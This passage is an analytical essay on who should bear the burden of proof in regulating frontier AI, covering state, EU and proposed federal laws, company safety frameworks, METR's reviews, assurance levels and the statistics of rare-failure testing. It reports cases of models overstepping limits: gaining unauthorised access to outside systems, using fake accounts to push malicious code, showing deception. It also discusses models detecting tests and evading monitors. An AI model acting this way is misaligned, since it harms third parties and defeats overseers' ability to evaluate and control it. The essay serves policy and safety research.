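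New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits don't start until 2028, and until then no state requires anyone outside the company to check what it publishes.

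The EU's AI Act puts a burden of persuasion on developers over whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the model. Unless it succeeds, it must evaluate the model, look for ways to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the developer can release the model first, which leaves the Commission to act afterward.

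| Law | Who makes the claim | Who tests | Who sees the evidence | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York from 2027 | The developer | The developer, or outsiders it chooses | The public sees frameworks and summaries; the state sees incident reports | The state can seek a fine |
| Illinois | The developer | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The auditor | The developer breaks the law, but release does not wait for the audit |
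| European Union | The developer | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model |

### How hard it should be to block a model

Two federal proposals would require outside evaluators. One is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The other is a draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress and that *Politico* published on 16 October.

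Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would register with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards and require a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

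The draft would also put a heavy burden of proof on the government. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. Their finding would not shift the burden to the developer, because the department would still have to make its own detailed case, and the court would not have to defer to the evaluators or the department.

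The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public (B in the formula from the first section). Calvin points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (A). The court would only have to check that the possible harm is large enough to qualify.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and blocking it for three months would cost $200 million if it turned out to be safe. The expected cost is $500 million for allowing it and $190 million for blocking it, so blocking is cheaper. But a judge might well decide that a 5% chance is not an "imminent" risk.

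Anthropic called the draft's contents "sensible policies" and said it had been advocating them since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The best argument for involving a court is that an administration with the power to block models could use it against a company it disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after its clash with the Pentagon, and Hashim thinks the draft reflects that fear. A court hearing is a sensible protection, but it need not come first. Congress could let the department suspend a model for 30 days on an evaluator's warning, after which the suspension would end unless the department proved its case in court.

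Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, including Illinois's audit requirement, so those audits might never begin. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, objected that the draft would replace state laws with federal rules that could not develop over time. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

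In November Amodei set out a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, whether or not anyone had shown that the stronger model was dangerous. Amodei opposes a general pause.

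Critics of regulation think this goes too far. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. A large company can afford evaluators more easily than a small one. That objection is weaker if the duties apply only to the largest developers, as they do in California and New York, but stronger if the rules let those developers choose and pay their own auditors.

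### The companies' own release standards

Since no law requires approval, the company that built a model usually decides whether to hold it back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI decides which level a model has reached and whether the safeguards are adequate.

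These internal rules can stop a release without a regulator or court proving anything. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

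The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's standards are more than publicity. It can't show how strict they are, because outsiders don't know how many other models came close to failing. OpenAI can also change these voluntary standards. The British police chiefs voluntarily raised their match threshold, then lowered it when they started losing leads.

Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, had dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. A lack of evidence used to count against continuing, but Anthropic can now continue while the question is unresolved. Amodei again defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, such as strong filters against biological misuse. Those steps are evidence of the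 company's intentions, but they don't replace a rule about what it does when it can't show that a model is safe.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a general claim such as "this model is safe" into smaller claims that reviewers can check separately. Engineers have long used safety cases for hazardous installations such as nuclear plants.

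Anthropic published something close to a safety case in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI.

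The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight numbered claims. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Some of the claims are:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
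- If a model does have such misalignment, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.

The second claim rests on four narrower ones about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the models in question were trained, and the results of alignment tests. A critic can therefore accept the training argument but reject the tests, and can see how much each claim matters to the conclusion.

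METR reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

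A made-up example shows why it matters which claim supports the conclusion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If the next model is far more capable and the chance that it could cause a catastrophe if misaligned rises to 50%, the overall risk becomes 2.5%, which is 50 times as high, even though the evidence about alignment and safeguards has not changed.

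Limited capability is therefore a good reason to accept one model but a poor reason to trust the next, and it is becoming harder to establish. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to be confident. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

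An evaluator may also believe a developer's conclusion without thinking that the developer has proved it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The evidence included a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, with only the company's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

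If Anthropic had been required to prove its claim from its own report, it would have failed, even though METR thought the claim was true. A critic required to prove that the model was dangerous would also have failed. No rule required either proof, so Anthropic published its report, METR published its objections, and the model stayed available.

### Who sees the evidence

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all its evidence because some of it could help malicious users or competitors. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic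 can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings.

METR publishes the terms of its reviews, which varied considerably over three months.

| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores and answers from Anthropic, an interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact it, but removed nothing |
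| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact it, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The September terms come from METR (2026), which did the work without pay. For the November assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and disclosed that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

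METR's better access thus did not give the public better evidence. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgment on the points where most of the evidence is missing. But METR did use its access to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

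Critics question whether METR is independent enough for this role. Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away METR's authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

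METR's critical reviews are evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because an AI company can end METR's access after a bad report, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. In the White House accord that Anthropic signed in 2026, companies only pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A law requiring access would solve this problem without making METR the permanent evaluator.

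Even a request for records can lead a company to find something it missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling records for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then broadened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Federal auditors' questions about face recognition had a similar effect at one agency.

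Government institutes also test models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute published its report in August, and both it and Anthropic published further investigations in October.

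They agreed that Mythos 5 had behaved more aggressively than the other models they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed on why newer models had behaved better. Training might have improved the models, or the models might have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the tests, their good results are much weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Readers could see the disagreement because the institute published its own account instead of leaving the matter to Anthropic.

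### Levels of assurance

"An independent evaluator reviewed the model" could mean that the evaluator read the company's report or spent months working inside its offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reviews.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
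| AAL-2 | More about risks across the whole company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An assurance level describes how far the auditor had to take the company's word for the evidence, so it is different from a standard of proof. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond doubt that a model was dangerous. A model might seem 99% likely to be safe in an AAL-1 audit only because the company had left out its worst results.

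Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply. This would address the problem Amazon raised when it dismissed an audit of an older version of Rekognition. It would also matter for safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. An earlier conclusion that relied on those filters would have needed review.

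A law can state a burden of proof precisely by combining a safety case with an assurance level. For example, it could require a developer to show, in an AAL-2 audit completed within the past six months, that its monitoring would detect a model trying to copy itself outside the company. If the auditor was not satisfied, the developer could not use the model for its own research until it had fixed the monitoring. This rule specifies the claim, who must prove it, who judges the proof and what happens if it fails, whereas "developers must manage catastrophic risk" specifies only who bears the burden.

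The auditor would still need a reliable way to test the monitoring. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that more people can work out what would count as proof. Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are strongest for information that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model, and much weaker for the design and results of a failed alignment test.

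## Where the comparison with frontier AI holds and where it fails

By 2000 government testers had an agreed way to measure how often face recognition fails, but people argued for two more decades over who should produce the measurements. People are having a similar argument about frontier AI, but they have no agreed way to measure the failures that matter most. The face recognition disputes are therefore a better guide to who should produce evidence about frontier AI, and when, than to what a good result proves.

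### Whoever holds the records should produce them

Tampa's police had the only logs of their cameras' mistakes and took four months to release them. AI developers similarly hold the results of their internal tests and the reports of what went wrong in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Calculating a failure rate requires both numbers, which the developer already has.

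The police could have learned what their system had done by reading their own files, but an AI developer may not know what its model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and that tests sometimes fail to reveal it. A duty to hand over records therefore achieves little without a duty to investigate, like the one the court enforced against South Wales Police. Some records are also dangerous to publish. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, the transcript should go to a government institute rather than the public.

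### Tests and pass marks should come before the results

Berlin's interior ministry did not define success before its station trial, so it could choose the most flattering figure afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration makes this harder for drug companies by requiring them to register clinical trials. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues suggest a similar register for AI developers' pre-release tests, which would include the data, measures and procedure. Kaur also proposes that developers state in advance what failure rate a test can detect and how the result will affect the decision.

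A test written in advance covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. Face recognition mostly fails in two familiar ways, a false match or a miss, but a new AI model may have an ability that no registered test measures. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare this gap with the stress tests used before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. Developers should be free to add tests later, as long as failures in those tests count and passing them can't cancel a failure in a registered test.

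### A benchmark is only the first stage

Jonathon Phillips and his co-authors wanted a face recognition product to be tested first on stored photographs, then in a staged setting, and then at the buyer's own site. For an AI model, the stages might be a fixed set of prompts, an exercise in a simulated company network, and a release to a few customers.

Benchmark prompts can be very different from what real users ask. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real users. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real questions. But most of those users were not trying to cause harm, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks.

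The final stage of face recognition testing, a trial in real use, is much harder to copy for frontier AI. If a street camera does badly in a trial, officers stop some innocent people and the city can switch the camera off. A trial release of a model that can help someone make a weapon could cause the disaster the trial was meant to rule out. For the worst dangers, testers have to rely on simulations, which are weaker evidence.

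### A withdrawal or an unfinished test is a result

Buyers saw full accuracy results for only three of the eight vendors that signed up for the government's 2000 test, because the rest withdrew or ran out of time. A frontier developer can leave a similar gap by turning down an outside evaluator, ending the evaluator's access early or abandoning a test that is going badly. Even an established regulator can have trouble getting companies to finish tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

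A developer that shelves a model after a worrying test has done what safety advocates want. If that decision counts as a failed inspection in the public record, other developers have a reason not to run the test. Developers also start and drop many small tests while building a model, and listing them all would make the few that matter hard to find. A better rule would cover only registered tests and outside evaluations, and would include the developer's reason for stopping in the public record.

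### Test the system in the settings people will use

Amazon and the ACLU argued over whether to test at a match threshold of 80% or 99%, while the sheriff's office that used the software set no threshold. An AI model's behaviour also depends on its settings, including its instructions, the tools it can use, the filters around it and how long it may work on a task. A test should use the version customers get.

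Listing the relevant settings is much harder for a general model than for a camera that does one job. Car safety testers can recreate the most common kinds of crash, but Guha and colleagues point out that developers build general models without a particular task in mind, so nobody knows all the uses in advance.

Testing a model only at its normal settings would be a mistake for the gravest dangers. A thief who steals the model can remove its filters, and some users will find ways around them. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators may need versions without safety training, and the ability to train them further, even if the public gets only monitored access. Developers need test results with the safeguards on, because most people will use the model that way, and with them off, in case they fail.

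### Permissions and bans should expire

Virginia's law allowing police face recognition expired after four years, and the earlier restrictions came back. Approval of an AI model would need to expire much sooner, perhaps after six months, because developers update their models and attackers find new methods of attack.

It would also need a rule about which updates require a new approval. The FDA has the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. According to Guha and colleagues, the agency has begun to explore letting manufacturers describe some future changes in their first application and make them later without applying again.

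An expiry date on an approval works only if somebody can still withdraw the product. Police can switch off a camera, and a developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can keep a copy. When a ban has an expiry date, a company may wait for the ban to end instead of gathering evidence. A law can reduce that temptation by specifying what evidence the review will consider.

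### Showing that a disaster will not happen

Supporters of face recognition had to show that it worked, which they could do by sending 400 volunteers past a camera and counting the matches. Frontier AI developers must also show that a model will not cause a catastrophe, and years without a catastrophe may mean only that a rare failure hasn't happened yet.

The possible harm also changes the standard of proof. If wrongly approving an AI model would be 9,999 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, then by the formula from the first section a regulator should block the model once the chance that it is unacceptable passes 0.01%. Experts could easily disagree about whether that chance is 0.001%, in which case the regulator should approve the model, or 0.1%, in which case it should block it.

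The duty to produce evidence also falls on a different kind of organisation. In *Bridges*, the court could hold the police responsible as a public body that had chosen to use the software. A frontier developer is usually a private company that builds the model, tests it and is often its first user. That worsens the conflict of interest, but there are far fewer developers to supervise than police forces. Virginia alone surveyed more than 150 forces, while only a few companies train the most capable models. Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work better in such a concentrated industry. They also note that drug companies have a strong reason to behave well because they will need the regulator's approval for their next product.

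A face-matching algorithm can't detect that it is being tested, but a capable AI model may do so and behave better than usual, or hide an ability. Test results also go out of date faster for frontier AI. A police force may keep the same algorithm for years, as British police did with Cognitec's, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may have abilities the old one lacked.

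### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose a model has the same probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some limit, a tester needs enough trials that a model at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

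For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur gives the first four figures in the table, and the last follows from the same formula.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Under this rule, a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit will pass at most one time in 20. That does not mean a model that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. The rule also allows no failures. With one failure in three million trials, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 1.6 in a million.

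Police can test for the failure rates they care about. For example, about 3,000 passes without a false alert would show that a live camera met the British guideline of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. AI benchmarks are often too small to show even that failure rate. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

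Frontier models may also need much lower failure rates because people use them so often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At one failure in a million, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures. A developer could accept that many failures if they were rude answers, but not if they were usable instructions for making a weapon.

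To show that a model will cause fewer than one failure on average over N uses, the developer has to show that its failure rate is below 1/N. That takes about 3N trials without a failure, or three times as many trials as uses.

Aircraft engineers have long had the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testing one such computer until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 at once would take 114 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* notes that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it is reliable enough.

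AI developers have an advantage because they can run many copies of a model at once and get short answers in seconds. At one cent per trial, three million trials would cost $30,000. But if each trial is a long task that costs $100, the total is $300 million. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was a failure. If the judge, which may be another AI model, misses one failure in five, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record is 25% higher than it would be if the judge caught every failure.

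### What testing alone cannot prove

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often produce many prompts from the same template, and a model that handles one well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur estimates that, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of prompts. Three million prompts would then be equivalent to about 880,000 independent ones, enough to rule out failure rates above 3.4 in a million. More trials don't help if they all differ from real use in the same important way. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it detects no test could pass any number of tests that it does detect.

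Tests of long tasks depend on another assumption. Testers may split a long task, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers, into stages and start the agent at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-stage task where the agent fails all ten attempts at each stage. They calculate how many attempts it could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%.

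If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the answer is only 10, because it no longer needs four successes in a row. The same clean record therefore supports very different claims. The test also can't show whether the agent will do better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points.

When failures are as rare as one in a million, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. A law that required developers to prove by testing alone that a model would never cause a catastrophe would in practice ban frontier models. If developers could instead release any model until critics demonstrated the danger in tests, the law would in practice permit almost everything, because critics would need about a million trials to expect to see one failure.

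Skilled attacks can provide stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. Kaur imagines an attack that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model but only 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the attack fails, a regulator who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was dangerous should lower that estimate to 10%. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful result to provide as much evidence. But testers can measure the 90% success rate only on a model they already know to be dangerous, and the figure will be too high if the new model is better at hiding its abilities.

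Developers can also combine safeguards. If a model attempts something harmful in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those attempts, fewer than one harmful attempt per million tasks should get through. About 3,000 trials without a failure could support each claim. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the model attempts harm than at other times.

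Some engineers hoped to use the same shortcut for flight software by having separate teams write several versions that would fail independently. Butler and Finelli rejected this because no experiment could confirm that the versions were independent at such low failure rates. Assuming independence is even riskier for an AI model that might learn what the monitor overlooks and exploit it.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. For example, a developer would have to explain why it believes its testers considered every route to harm, why a model that fails a test task would also fail at the dangerous one, and how the testers knew they had seen everything the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify such assumptions about people misusing a model, but see no clear way to do so for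 a model acting on its own.

One proposal would halt development of high-risk systems if the developer could not justify its assumptions. Applied strictly today, this rule would stop much frontier work, and developers could not satisfy it just by working harder on their tests. The case for it therefore has to rest on how bad a catastrophe would be.

### The case for approval before release

The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to persuade a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with drugs. It objects to letting them release a model just because outside evaluators have found nothing wrong. The possible harm, it argues, includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity, while the benefit of releasing early is having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Evaluators may also be unable to detect the danger, and developers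 have more money, expertise and access to the models than evaluators do. The essay concedes that nobody knew concretely what evidence would be enough, but says companies should have to develop the necessary tests.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses requiring a licence to release the most dangerous models, and perhaps also to develop them, because someone could steal a model before its release and a company may already be using it internally. The United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins.

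Two objections to regulating AI in 2023 were that licensing the systems of the time might be excessive and that premature rules could become hard to change. Models have become far more capable since then, so the first objection is weaker now. The second still applies, because a law that names particular tests may stay in force after those tests stop being useful.

Drug approval works by combining compulsory testing with the power to refuse. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies follow the FDA's testing rules because they need the results to get approval, and that they test more than they otherwise would. But the FDA approves a molecule that stays the same. It also knows many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and companies can't easily hide their trials.

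Frontier AI doesn't meet these conditions well. Other people can modify an approved model, some of the worst possible harms have never happened, and a regulator may not see every model or test. A model can also be dangerous before release because a thief could use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials can stay on a shelf without doing much harm.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let American regulators act only against drugs already on sale, and companies did not have to prove that a drug was effective until 1962. AI regulators could also start with reporting rules and add stronger powers as testing improves. The main risk, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that a catastrophe may happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

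### Delay and regulators who cannot judge the evidence

The FDA took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018, according to Guha and colleagues. A frontier developer might replace its model in that time. They also cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market and worry that licensing would favour already large companies. That figure includes research and development as well as approval, so it overstates what an AI licence would add.

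Delaying a safe model also harms people who would have benefited from it, for example through a treatment it helped find or a security flaw it helped fix. These losses belong in B, the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable system. If only some countries require approval, developers may move to the others. But stricter rules can also spread, as Carpenter and Ezell note happened when Europe, which once had looser drug rules than the United States, moved towards the American standard.

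A regulator also needs people who can judge the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the METR team working inside Anthropic has six people. More staff would help, but experts also make mistakes. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident rates are often wrong, and does not attribute this to bad intent. Officials who can't evaluate a safety case may approve almost everything and give the public false confidence, or refuse almost everything and in effect impose a ban that no legislature chose.

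Regulators can work out in advance how much test evidence they need. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who believes that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That regulator should approve the model only if, after testing, the odds that it is safe are at least 100 to 1. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one fails half as often, 915 prompts without a failure are enough. If an unsafe model fails once in 10,000 prompts, and an acceptable one again half as often, the regulator needs 92,097. Approval based on prompt tests is therefore practical for common harms but not for very rare ones.

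The case for prior approval is strongest when nobody can reverse the release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or shut it down, which usually lowers A, the harm from wrongly allowing an unacceptable system. The developer could therefore be allowed to release such a model unless the regulator objects within 60 days. Publishing the weights is permanent, so the developer should need the regulator's explicit approval first.

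Before releasing a model that runs on its own computers, a developer could be required to prove something narrower than general safety, such as its ability to detect a serious attack and shut the model down within an hour. The regulator could check this with unannounced drills. A quick shutdown would not help if the model had already given someone instructions for a weapon or copied itself elsewhere. For those dangers, the developer would still need to present evidence before release, and the regulator would need to decide how much doubt to accept.
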